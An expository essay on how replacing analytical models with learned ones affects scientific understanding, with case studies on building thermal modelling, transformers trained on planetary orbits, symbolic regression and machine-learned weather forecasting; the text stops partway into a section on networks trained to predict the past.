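# Loss of understanding when learned models replace analytical modelling

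## What engineers know about a system they can analyse, and what a learned model changes

An analytical model describes a system in equations, rules or tables that people derived and can reason from. Newton's law of gravitation is one, and so is the formula a heating engineer uses to choose a radiator. A learned model is a function, today usually a neural network, whose parameters a computer has fitted to data. Engineers and scientists have replaced analytical models with learned ones in many tasks, mostly because the learned ones predicted better or ran faster. Afterwards, they may know less than they did about the system or about the model they depend on. How much knowledge they lose, and whether anyone can recover it, varies a great deal from case to case.

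### One bedroom, modelled twice

In *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling* (2021), Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues set out to predict the temperature of a bedroom in Dübendorf, Switzerland, up to three days ahead, so that a controller could plan the heating. Water panels in the ceiling heat or cool the bedroom, which adjoins a living room. The researchers had more than three years of measurements.

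The usual analytical model of such a room is a resistance-capacitance model. It borrows its form from electrical circuits: the room stores heat as a capacitor stores charge, and the walls resist the flow. In time steps of fifteen minutes, a simple version is

$$T_{k+1} = T_k + aP_k + sQ_k - b\,(T_k - T^{out}_k) - c\,(T_k - T^{liv}_k)$$

Here T is the bedroom's temperature, P is the heating power (negative for cooling), and Q is the sunlight. The last two terms are the heat that leaks outdoors and into the living room. The constants have physical meanings. The constant a is small if the room holds a lot of heat, and b is small if the outside wall is well insulated.

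Di Natale and colleagues give rules of thumb for this room. Full heating warms it by about 1 °C in two hours, and it cools by about 1.5 °C in six hours when the air outside is 25 °C colder. In the equation, full heating adds 0.125 °C per step and b is about 0.0025. They set the starting value of c using the same rule as for b.

With those numbers an engineer can calculate the effect of a change without making it and waiting for a winter's data. Doubling the thermal resistance of the outside wall halves b, so the room would lose about 0.75 °C in those six hours instead of 1.5. The equation also shows how long the effect of a burst of heating lasts. After j steps, each unit of power still adds a(1−b−c)^(j−1) to the room's temperature, so half the warmth has gone after about 35 hours.

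The limits of the model are visible in the same way. Suppose the heating runs at full power on a dull day, with the living room as warm as the bedroom. The temperature settles when heating balances leakage, at 50 °C above the outdoor air. With the better wall, it settles at 100 °C above it, which is implausible. The fault is in the term aP, which treats the power as independent of the room's temperature, whereas a water panel delivers less heat as the room approaches the temperature of the water. The limit of the textbook pendulum model is even clearer. Its simple solution replaces the sine of the angle with the angle itself, as *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (2025) also does. The resulting error is easy to calculate and grows from half a percent at 10 degrees to about 21 percent at 60.

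When the equation gives a wrong prediction, the engineer has only a few possible causes to check. The resistance-capacitance model in Dübendorf was off by 0.19 °C on average after one hour and by 1.48 °C after three days. This is partly because engineers usually fit such models one step at a time, so small errors accumulate as each prediction feeds the next. The sunlight term may also contribute, because the instruments measure light falling on a horizontal surface, and that measurement is not proportional to the light's effect through a window.

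Di Natale and colleagues also modelled the bedroom with a long short-term memory network, a neural network that carries information forward through a sequence. They gave it all the measurements, along with the month, weekday and time of day, but built no physics into it. It had the lowest error of all their models on the training data. But when they ran it from the same starting conditions with different heating and cooling powers, it predicted a warmer room with the cooling on than with the heating on.

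The measurements largely explain this. People heat when it is cold and cool when it is hot, so three years of records contain almost nothing about heating in July. A network can probably predict most of the variation in temperature from the weather and the calendar. In a follow-up on three connected rooms, *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks*, Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2022) again found networks that fitted the temperatures very accurately while ignoring the physics, and warned that the good scores could mislead.

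The researchers' own remedy was a hybrid model, which keeps some known equations, here the heating and leakage terms, and uses a network to learn the rest. After three days its average error was 0.88 °C, against 1.48 °C for the resistance-capacitance model, although the older model was still better over the first hour. The comparison somewhat favours the hybrid, since the researchers concede that a better physical model of the room may exist. Even so, the gain in accuracy is large enough to show why people are tempted to replace readable equations with learned models.

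### How training sets the weights

A neural network performs a long series of simple arithmetic steps in units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

The weights start as small random numbers. Training then runs the network on measured inputs and scores how far its outputs are from what happened. This score is called the loss. For the bedroom, it was the squared temperature error, averaged over every step of the three days. The training program calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, moves all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats. Engineers hold back some of the data to test the result, because a network can fit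 its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. The bedroom network overfitted, with an average loss of 0.76 thousandths on the training data and 2.17 thousandths on the held-back data. The hybrid's losses were 1.91 and 1.78 thousandths.

Nothing in this procedure refers to walls or windows. Each weight has its value because that value, together with those of the other weights, lowered the total error. The layer sizes that Di Natale and colleagues report imply roughly three million weights, and none of them is the b that an engineer would use to work out the effect of better insulation.

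Swapping two units in the same layer, together with all their connections, rearranges a network's numbers without changing the function it computes. Trained networks also differ by much more than such swaps. In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) described training one small network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights. He got 32 distinct solutions with about equal errors on test data, and each gave a different picture of how the inputs produced the output.

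In *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, Buijsman and Durán (2024) hold that neural networks differ fundamentally from other models, including other statistical ones, in having no explicit physical quantities. They except neuroscience, where an artificial neuron can stand for a real one. The weights have no assigned meaning, but researchers might still discover one afterwards.

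A symbol in a formula may not have a clear meaning either. In the hybrid model of the bedroom, the fitted values of a, b and c depended on the random seed, and the researchers could not explain them. Breiman found the same problem in ordinary regression, which fits a weighted sum of variables. Choosing the best five out of 30 variables means choosing among about 140,000 equations. Many of these typically fit within one percent of the best, but they differ in which variables they show to be important.

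### Target, mechanism and behaviour

"Understanding the model" can mean at least three things, and replacing an analytical model with a learned one can destroy one of them and leave the others. Knowledge of the target is knowing why the real system behaves as it does, such as why a room cools at night. Knowledge of the mechanism is knowing how the model computes its outputs. Knowledge of the behaviour is knowing what the model will output and where it will fail.

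An engineer with the resistance-capacitance equation has a fair amount of all three. An engineer with the plain network can read every weight and repeat every multiplication, but that does not amount to knowing the mechanism. Beisbart and Räz (2022) point out in *Philosophy of science at sea* that scientists who know all the parameters of a deep network still cannot easily match the activity of its units to features they recognise in the data. The held-back data gave the engineer good knowledge of how the network behaved in ordinary weeks, but what the engineer believed about its behaviour under unusual heating was wrong until somebody tried it.

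Di Natale and colleagues lost none of their knowledge of the target system, because that knowledge was never in the network. They knew that heating warms rooms, so they recognised the prediction as nonsense. If nobody had understood the system, the same two curves might have been mistaken for a discovery.

People can also understand how a model works without understanding what it models. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, mentions Ray Fair's 1978 election model, which predicts that a strong economy returns the party in power. The rule is easy to follow, but political scientists objected that it would not be a theory until someone explained the correlation. Physicists often accept the opposite, understanding the target but not the model, when they train a network to imitate a slow simulation. According to Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting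 "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, the original simulation supplies most of the scientific explanation, and the fast copy can be a black box as long as physicists establish where it is valid.

Scholars disagree about whether an opaque model can add to knowledge of its target. One view is that a doctor may learn from a network that a tumour is cancerous without anyone understanding tumours better. Beisbart and Räz contrast this view with the philosopher Emily Sullivan's argument that the obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of insight into how the model relates to the thing modelled. She argues that limited knowledge of how the model works is enough where that link is well supported, as she thinks it can be for a network that recognises melanoma. The bedroom example suggests that the link needs checking one input at a time, because the network's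 low overall error was no evidence that it had the effect of heating right.

Engineers can learn how a model behaves from theory as well as from tests. Its behaviour is usually hardest to know on data that are out of distribution, meaning unlike the data it was trained on. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the predictions of a two-layer ReLU network quickly become linear along any line leading away from the origin, once they are beyond the range of the training data. A network of this type fitted to a few seconds of a pendulum's swing will therefore continue the curve as a straight line. The result does not automatically apply to other networks. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) tested a network that used a smoother function, the GELU, and found that its output grew on both sides, although a single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens on the other.

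Engineers often discover a learned model's limits when it fails. Buijsman and Durán describe a network from 2018 that replaced part of a climate model. It was highly accurate on its test cases but broke down once the sea surface was more than 4 °C warmer. The climate scientists who built it attributed the failure to overfitting, while the philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh argues that it happened because the network did not represent physical processes.

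### Opacity, in networks and in simulations

Philosophers were discussing this kind of ignorance before neural networks became common in science. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of it that matters for knowledge. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. From here on, "opacity" means essential opacity, where people cannot know every step that matters in a computation. Which steps matter depends on the case. For example, one mathematician may need to see a line of a proof that another would skip.

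Humphreys was writing about simulations, in reply to two critics, Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who denied that computers had raised any new philosophical problem. They compared an ordinary pendulum with a double pendulum, in which a second pendulum hangs from the first. The double pendulum's equations have to be solved numerically by computer, but their terms mean the same as before. Humphreys replied that applying an equation takes more than knowing what its terms mean, and that an exact solution, if someone found one, would remove the opacity between model and application. Both points seem right, and they concern different kinds of knowledge. Someone who relies on the numerical solution loses some knowledge of the mechanism, but still knows the lengths and masses and can lengthen a rod and run the program again.

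Creel objects to treating transparency as one thing, and distinguishes three levels:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rule by which the program turns inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in one particular run, on particular hardware and data.

She argues that a program can have any of these without the others. Her example of a problem at the level of the run is a telescope carried by a balloon, where cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data. Studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal this. Her example for structure is a large sky survey in which cosmologists ran the same mathematical model through two standard software packages. The comparison exposed coding errors that the field had not noticed, although everyone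 knew the equations.

Neural networks are opaque mainly at the functional level. Creel writes that in a small network, it is possible to trace every unit's response to a new image and so predict the classification. But we still don't know the learned algorithm, that is, why this arrangement of weights succeeds and how much each unit contributes. The learning algorithm used to train the network is standard textbook material, and much confusion comes from mistaking knowledge of it for knowledge of the learned algorithm.

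Large analytical models can be opaque at the functional level too. A climate model joins sub-models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation, which different groups wrote at different times. Programmers make them work together by adding kludges, which are patches not motivated by theory. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg concluded from this that nobody can work out how far each sub-model is responsible for the whole model's successes and failures. Creel accepts that some of this opacity may be permanent but thinks scientists should still try to reduce it. A mild form of the problem can arise even when modelling a single building. Detailed simulation packages follow the laws of physics, but Di Natale and colleagues call them notoriously hard to calibrate.

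So the contrast between analytical and learned models is one of degree. Gambhir and colleagues take it as an axiom that the two differ only in size. They mention calculations in the theory of the strong nuclear force that follow from first principles but that hardly anyone could interpret in full, though physicists can still recognise parts of the answer. Size explains much of the lost knowledge of the mechanism, but it explains the bedroom example less well. A modeller can find the reflectivity of clouds in a very large climate program, change it and see what follows, unless kludges in the program get in the way. The bedroom network is tiny by comparison, yet it has no such setting for the wall.

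### Two cultures of statistics

Breiman gave the best-known account of the choice between the two ways of working. He had left academic probability theory for consulting, and when he returned to a university thirteen years later, he found statisticians divided into two cultures. The data modelling culture assumes that a particular random process produced the data, such as a linear regression. It estimates the model's parameters, checks whether the fit is acceptable and draws conclusions from them. The algorithmic modelling culture treats the process as unknown, looks for any function that predicts well, and judges it by its accuracy on new data. Breiman guessed that 98 percent of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2 percent to the second.

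He sided with the minority, and partly for the sake of understanding. Conclusions from a fitted data model are about the model's mechanism, he wrote, and if the model imitates nature badly they may be wrong about nature. Standard tests of fit rarely catch this when there are many variables. The price of accuracy was plain to him as well. He gave decision trees, which are flow charts of simple questions, an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Random forests, which let many such trees vote, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. On one task, recognising printed letters, the forest cut the error from 12.4 to 3.4 percent. His advice was to go for accuracy first and then try to understand why. (Whether one needs to understand at all is a further dispute.)

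The bedroom equation does not fit neatly into either camp. Breiman criticised models that statisticians assume because they are convenient, but the equation's heat-flow terms come from physics that people had tested long before anyone measured this room. His criticism therefore has less force here, though the error of 1.48 °C shows that it still has some.

*From inference to prediction* (Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski, 2026) measures how far science has moved from inference to prediction. It covers 4.9 million publications from 1990 to 2025 that mention at least one of 255 techniques in the title or abstract, and sorts the techniques by purpose. Techniques for inference, such as linear and logistic regression, are used to find out how a phenomenon works. Techniques for prediction, such as deep neural networks, are used to estimate outcomes. Since about 2016, linear and logistic regression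 have lost share among these papers, while deep learning has grown faster than the scientific literature as a whole in every broad domain. According to the paper, the decline of regression is especially marked in the health, life and social sciences, where researchers used to insist on interpretable methods.

They see two waves of adoption. From 2015 to 2021, researchers adopted deep networks that they trained themselves on their own data and could describe in a methods section. After 2022, the fastest growth was in large language models, where the researcher writes the prompt and a company controls the training data, weights and updates. Commercial secrecy then adds to the technical opacity.

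The displacement is relative and far from complete. Over the whole period, logistic regression is the most frequent technique, appearing in 11 percent of the papers, compared with 4 percent for deep learning. When fields are compared individually before and after 2015, regression roughly keeps its share in the social sciences, economics and business, which is hard to reconcile with the decline reported for the social sciences as a domain. Papers are also classified by the name of the technique, so a neural network counts as prediction even if its users wanted an explanation. Studies that ran a regression routinely and left it out of the abstract may not be counted, so the figures may overstate how far inference has declined.

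## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the law of gravity

Nobody has an exact law for the temperature of a bedroom, so it is hard to say what a network that predicts it ought to contain. Orbits make a cleaner test, because physicists know the law behind them. Astronomers also predicted orbits well before anyone knew that law. Early in the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. His ellipses gave excellent predictions but did not explain why planets move that way. Isaac Newton explained it later in the century, with his laws of motion and a force of gravity between any two bodies:

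$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler could already predict where Mars would be a year later. Newton's equation also gives the strength of the Sun's pull on Mars, and it applies to comets, tides and falling stones.

### A transformer trained on simulated solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law of gravity. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The orbits were shaped like those of known planets around other stars, and the stars varied tenfold in mass. They left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny, so every planet followed a perfect ellipse. For each system, they recorded the positions at intervals of either a week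 or six months and joined them into one long sequence.

They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on these sequences. A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models, and it predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. The researchers divided each axis of space into 7,000 bins, so the network chose each coordinate from a fixed set, as a language model chooses each word from a fixed vocabulary. Giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers worked less well.

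The transformer predicted very accurately on systems it had not been trained on, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than guessing the average). Even a hundred steps ahead, its squared error was roughly a thousandth of that from assuming the planet does not move.

### The inductive bias probe

Many different functions can produce the same orbits, so accuracy alone cannot show whether the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics. Vafa and colleagues looked instead at its inductive bias, the kind of function a learning method tends to settle on when the data allow several. A physicist who sees a few measurements of some new quantity will try to relate it to masses, positions and velocities. If predicting orbits had given the transformer the same tendency, it should show when the transformer learns a new task from a few examples. Their test, the inductive bias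 probe, goes as follows:

1. Describe each orbit by its Newtonian state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Invent a quantity that depends only on this state, such as a random weighted sum, and calculate it for 100 examples.
2. Fine-tune the transformer on those examples. That is, train the finished network a little further, so that it now outputs the invented quantity.
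3. Repeat this with 100 different quantities, always starting from the original transformer, to get 100 fine-tuned copies.
4. Run all the copies on the same new orbits, and compare their outputs for one orbit with their outputs for another.
5. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input.

If two orbits are in almost the same state, any simple function of the state has almost the same value for both, so each copy should give nearly the same output for both. If the states are far apart, the outputs should usually differ. The oracle behaves this way, but the transformer often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

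The comparison puts the transformer at a slight disadvantage. The oracle received the planet's mass, which can't be inferred from the positions because it has almost no effect on the planet's orbit. But Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions depend on both masses, and the results hardly changed.

### From force predictions to formulas

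They then tested force directly by fine-tuning the transformer on our solar system, giving it the true force on each planet at 1 percent of the points. It predicted the forces at the other points poorly. An oracle that looked up the two most similar known states and used their forces did well, so the 1 percent contained enough information to predict the rest.

To find out what rule the transformer's predictions followed, if any, the researchers fine-tuned it again on thousands of varied solar systems to predict only the strength of the force. They included two true values from every test orbit. The masses do not change along an orbit, so this left only the effect of distance to work out. They then ran a symbolic regression on the outputs.

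Symbolic regression is a search for a short formula that fits data or reproduces a network's outputs. Scientists have long done it by hand, as Cranmer (2023) notes in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, which describes PySR, the program that Vafa and colleagues used. PySR stores a formula as a tree, in which each operation, variable or number is a node. It starts with thousands of small random formulas, then repeatedly picks a few and alters a copy of the best one, for instance by changing a plus to a times or by swapping branches with another formula. Now and then it simplifies the algebra and adjusts the constants. It returns the most accurate formula it has found at each length.

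Kepler's third law makes a small example. Suppose the data are the distances of the six planets Kepler knew, in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun (a), and the lengths of their years in Earth years (T). Three of the formulas the search might try are:

| Formula | Nodes | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| T = a | 1 | 37% |
| T = a × a | 3 | 69% |
| T = a × √a | 4 | under 0.1% |

The third formula is Kepler's law. A longer formula could fit the rounding errors in the data a little better, but it would not be worth the extra nodes. Researchers usually choose the formula at which the error drops sharply for a small increase in length.

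Newton's law is not much longer. With the operations that Vafa and colleagues allowed, it takes eight nodes without the constant, and the search could go up to 20. They ran the search on five random samples of solar systems, which they call galaxies, and got these results:

| Source | The force is proportional to | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² | both masses and the distance |
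| Galaxy 1 | (1.45 + sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24))) / (m₂ + 1/r) | the star's mass and the distance |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) | the planet's mass |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) | the planet's mass |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(1/m₁ + r + 8569.2) | the planet's mass and the distance |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) | the star's mass |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. The formula for Galaxy 2 is nearly constant if m₁, the planet's mass, is in solar masses, because no simulated planet had more than a thousandth of a solar mass. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from the oracle's predictions.

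Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample. This may overinterpret the formulas, because symbolic regression always returns one, and these results could simply mean that no short formula fits the transformer's outputs. Newton's law does not describe the outputs under either interpretation.

The same researchers gave three language models from 2025 the positions in an orbit and 10 of its 450 force values, and asked them to predict the rest. The models were not told that the values were forces. Most of their predictions were poor, although such models learn from text that contains a great deal of physics.

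### Why the force was missing

Networks trained to predict the next step may learn only what that step requires. Vafa and colleagues found signs of this in the board game Othello. They took a network that predicted moves and fine-tuned it to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but in ways that left the list of legal moves correct. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for a corresponding explanation in the orbit experiment and found two causes, the bins and the long record of past positions.

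The transformer represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers, which training adjusts from a random start. Neighbouring bins are only about 0.014 of the Earth–Sun distance apart, but at first their lists are as unrelated as those of any other two bins, so training has to discover which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues measured its progress with linear decoding, which looks for a weighted sum of the numbers in each list that gives the bin's true coordinate. The R² was about 0.86, up from about zero at the start, but the decoded coordinates were still so rough that a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, the network cannot correctly calculate a planet's distance from the Sun or the inverse square of that distance.

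More data would help only slowly. In a simpler experiment with sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that the shortfall in R² followed

$$1-R^2 \approx 0.52\;\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}}$$

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. By this formula, doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Their first change was therefore to replace the bins with ordinary coordinates. As with the bedroom equation, small errors then build up when each prediction feeds the next, until the predicted planet falls into the Sun or flies away. This is probably why Vafa and colleagues had avoided ordinary coordinates. The second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the best amount of noise and the best number of bins, the network without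 bins predicted better than the network with bins at every dataset size they tried.

Still, the network had not learned to predict orbits from the gravitational force, as Newton did. When it was given 100 past positions, Liu and colleagues could decode the shape and orientation of the ellipse from its internal activity with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. Their third change was to give the network just the current position and the one before. The R² was then about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

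Newton's laws of motion explain why two positions make such a difference. They determine a planet's acceleration, so over a short time step Δt its next position is approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + (\Delta t)^2\,\mathbf{a}_t$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at the same speed. The last term is the bend caused by gravity, where the acceleration **a** is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees two positions can get the straight line by simple arithmetic, but to predict the bend it has to compute something proportional to the force. It cannot just fit an ellipse, because two points do not determine an ellipse around the Sun by geometry alone. With 100 points, fitting the curve is easy, and the noise averages out. The long-context network predicted better than the short-context one, so choosing between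 them on accuracy would have meant picking the one in which the force was harder to find.

Two features of the experiment limit what it can show. All the orbits were around a star of the same mass, so the network only had to learn how gravity varies with position. The equation above also implies that any network that predicts accurately from two positions must compute the bend in some form, so the set-up nearly guarantees that the force can be found inside the network.

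### Whether fine-tuning erased the evidence

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the transformer did encode the force and that fine-tuning destroyed it. They repeated the orbit experiment but kept the trained weights fixed and looked for a weighted sum of the internal activity that gave the force. On systems unlike the training data, this sum had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. They found that fine-tuning had weakened the traces of speed and distance in the later layers, and they attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

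This is a serious objection to the solar-system test. It applies less well to the five formulas, because Vafa and colleagues report that they got those by fine-tuning on systems with varied stars. The formula Internò and colleagues recovered is also only partly Newton's. Their best candidate was 0.1/r² plus a term that depends on the distance and the star's mass, whereas in Newton's law both masses multiply 1/r². The two simpler candidates they list have no separate 1/r² term.

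The two groups are partly measuring different things. A quantity can be present in a network's activity without affecting how the network learns a new task, which Vafa and colleagues had already given as a reason for not relying on decoding. So the transformer may well hold a usable trace of the force without using it to learn new tasks. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) go further in *From Observation to Insight*, taking the orbit result as evidence that such models often fail to learn real mechanisms at all. They argue that no later analysis can make up for this and that the training itself has to encourage explanation. The correlation of 0.91 makes their conclusion look too strong for this network, although the trace was found by someone who already knew about force and needed that knowledge to find it.

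### Looking for physics in the weights

If nobody knew what to look for, one could try inspecting the network's weights for signs of the law. Tucny, Durve and Succi did this in *Is the end of Insight in sight?* (2025), using a network that predicts the flow of a very thin gas around cylinders. Physicists know the governing law here too, the Boltzmann equation, which describes how molecules travel and collide. The network had nine hidden layers of 100 units and was trained on data from a conventional simulation, with a penalty for violating conservation of mass and momentum.

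A program that solves the Boltzmann equation on a grid mostly links each point to its neighbours, so the non-zero blocks in its table of coefficients lie close to the diagonal. The researchers hoped to find some trace of this pattern in the network, but its weights followed a bell curve around zero, as if drawn at random. They tentatively conclude that the network and the simulation reach the same answer by largely separate methods, and that the network's method doesn't use physical insight.

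The study's evidence is weaker than its conclusion requires. The published curves show how many weights have each value but not where those weights are in the network. Shuffling the weights would ruin the predictions without changing the curves, so the network must have structure that the curves cannot show. The hidden units also don't represent places in the gas, so there was little reason to expect links between neighbours. The study does establish that the physics is not visible at a glance, even in a small network whose training included physical equations. Other methods, such as sparse autoencoders, examine a network's activity instead of its raw weights.

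### Laws found by search

Symbolic regression has recovered the law of gravity from a trained neural network. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a graph network on 30 years of positions for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. The network computes an interaction for every pair of bodies and adds up the interactions acting on each one. They then used PySR, a symbolic regression program, to find a formula for the part that computes the interactions. Out of more than a hundred million formulas, the one with the best balance of error and length had the form of Newton's law.

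The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network it came from. When the researchers replaced the network's interaction function with the formula and estimated the masses again, the average error fell from 9.1 to 1.6 percent. They point out that the formula should also work for galaxies, whereas the network is reliable only for inputs like its training data.

But the network's design already included two of Newton's laws of motion. It divided the total interaction on each body by an adjustable number, which is his second law with that number as the mass. It also made the interactions within each pair equal and opposite, which is his third law. Lemos and colleagues say the method needed these assumptions. The data also helped, because they came from NASA's HORIZONS service, which computes positions from a gravitational model fitted to observations, so they already followed the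 law of gravity very closely. Kepler, by contrast, worked from Tycho Brahe's naked-eye measurements.

Liu and colleagues assumed much less, only that the next position depends on the last two. But they chose two because they knew that Newtonian mechanics works that way, even though the prediction errors pointed towards a longer context. They acknowledge that they also had to know about force to look for it. *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws* (2026), which reaches the law of gravitation in steps via Kepler's third law, also concedes that it works within Newtonian concepts.

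*NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance* (Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues, 2026) may describe the search that assumes least, although people still decided beforehand that the answer would be a differential equation. From 30 years of daily positions for 308 asteroids, the search recovered the inverse-square force and Kepler's rule that an orbiting body sweeps out equal areas in equal times. It used two methods: one combines terms from a fixed list, and the other searches over the structure of the equations and finds laws that the first one misses.

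The orbit studies mainly show that people who know the general form of a law can set up a search that finds the rest. They don't show that a network trained only to predict will arrive at the law without such help. This kind of search is still useful, because scientists often know which quantities matter and what constraints a formula must satisfy, but not the formula itself. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes how a graph network and symbolic regression produced a new formula in cosmology for the concentration of dark matter, based on the masses of nearby structures.

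*Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization* (Grundner, Beucler and colleagues, 2023) seeks an equation for cloud cover, for which there was no known law. Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells typically 50 to 100 km wide, too coarse to show individual clouds, so they must estimate how much of each cell is cloudy from averages such as humidity and temperature. The climate model ICON uses a rule that depends almost entirely on relative humidity. Grundner and colleagues took data from a simulation with cells about 2.5 km wide, averaged them to the coarse scale, and searched for a formula that satisfied physical constraints.

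Their best formula has 11 adjustable numbers and an R² of 0.94, comparable to neural networks trained for the same task. When they adapted it to a reconstruction of past weather that draws on observations, it did better than the other schemes they tested, including the neural networks. Climate scientists can read the formula, check that it respects the constraints and put it directly into a model. But it is still a summary of what one simulation does, and it explains much less about clouds than Newton's law explains about orbits.

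## Weather forecasting: learned models tested against atmospheric physics

In weather forecasting, the physical theory came before the successful learned models, whereas Kepler could predict orbits before anyone knew the law behind them. Physicists had the main equations of the atmosphere by the early twentieth century, and weather centres have solved them by computer since the 1950s. In the last few years, neural networks that contain none of these equations have begun to forecast better than the programs that solve them.

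### Two ways to compute tomorrow's weather

A physics-based forecasting program divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells and stores the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each one. It then applies the conservation of mass, energy and water, and Newton's second law. For the eastward wind u, Newton's law is roughly

$$\frac{du}{dt} = f v - \frac{1}{\rho}\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} + F$$

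Here v is the northward wind, ρ the density of the air, p the pressure and x the distance eastward. The first term is the deflection caused by the Earth's rotation, and it is stronger nearer the poles. The second is the push from high pressure towards low. The program estimates this push from the pressure difference between neighbouring cells, works out how the wind changes over the next few minutes, and repeats. Outside the tropics the two terms nearly cancel, so the wind blows along lines of equal pressure. Meteorologists call this geostrophic balance, and several tests of learned models rely on it.

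F stands for friction and all other processes smaller than a cell. The program estimates F with approximate rules, such as ICON's rule for cloud cover.

A forecast also needs a starting state, and no set of instruments measures every cell. Weather centres estimate this state through data assimilation, which adjusts a forecast made a few hours earlier to fit the latest observations from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations. Applying the same process to decades of old observations produces a reanalysis, a complete gridded record of past weather. The most widely used is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

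Learned models use a much simpler procedure, which *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes. Usually, a network receives the state of the whole atmosphere at one time and outputs the state 6 to 24 hours later. It trains on about 40 years of reanalysis, and for longer forecasts it takes its own output as the next input. A ten-day forecast can take only ten steps, whereas PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model that the same researchers used, would take 720.

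Most early learned models were trained to minimise squared or absolute error, and they produce smooth forecasts with weakened extremes. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the smoothing to this training. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, with winds of 40 metres per second in the town it hits and 10 in the other. A forecast that picks one town has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 1,800 if it is wrong, which averages 900. A forecast of 25 for both towns always has a total squared error of 450, so training favours it even though it describes weather that cannot happen.

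Newer models avoid the problem by producing an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of likely outcomes. GenCast does this by refining random noise into a plausible next state. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble instead runs its equations 50 times, slightly varying the starting state and the rules for small-scale processes.

### Accuracy, cost and use

ECMWF has run a learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one since 2025. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested the ensemble version of AIFS in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*. The UK's Met Office is developing another learned model, FastNet, with the Alan Turing Institute. Google produces forecasts with its own models, including GenCast and the newer WeatherNext 2.

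Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared two Google models, WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. They measured how far the whole range of forecasts lay from what happened. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's error was 25 percent lower than the ensemble's, and GenCast's was 17 percent lower.

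Part of this gain is available without a learned weather model. Forecasters routinely correct physics-based forecasts for statistical biases, and a simple correction cut the error by 14 percent. Against the corrected forecasts, the advantage shrinks to about 13 percent for WeatherNext 2 and 3 percent for GenCast. ECMWF has also moved its ensemble to a finer grid since 2022.

The difference in computation is much larger. A trained network produces a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, while a physics-based system needs a supercomputer. Chen and colleagues estimate that the network can be 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

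### Predicting the past

A learned model's design does not restrict it to predicting forward in time. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore trained pairs of networks with the same design on the same data. In each pair, one network learned to predict the next day's weather and the other learned to predict the previous day's.

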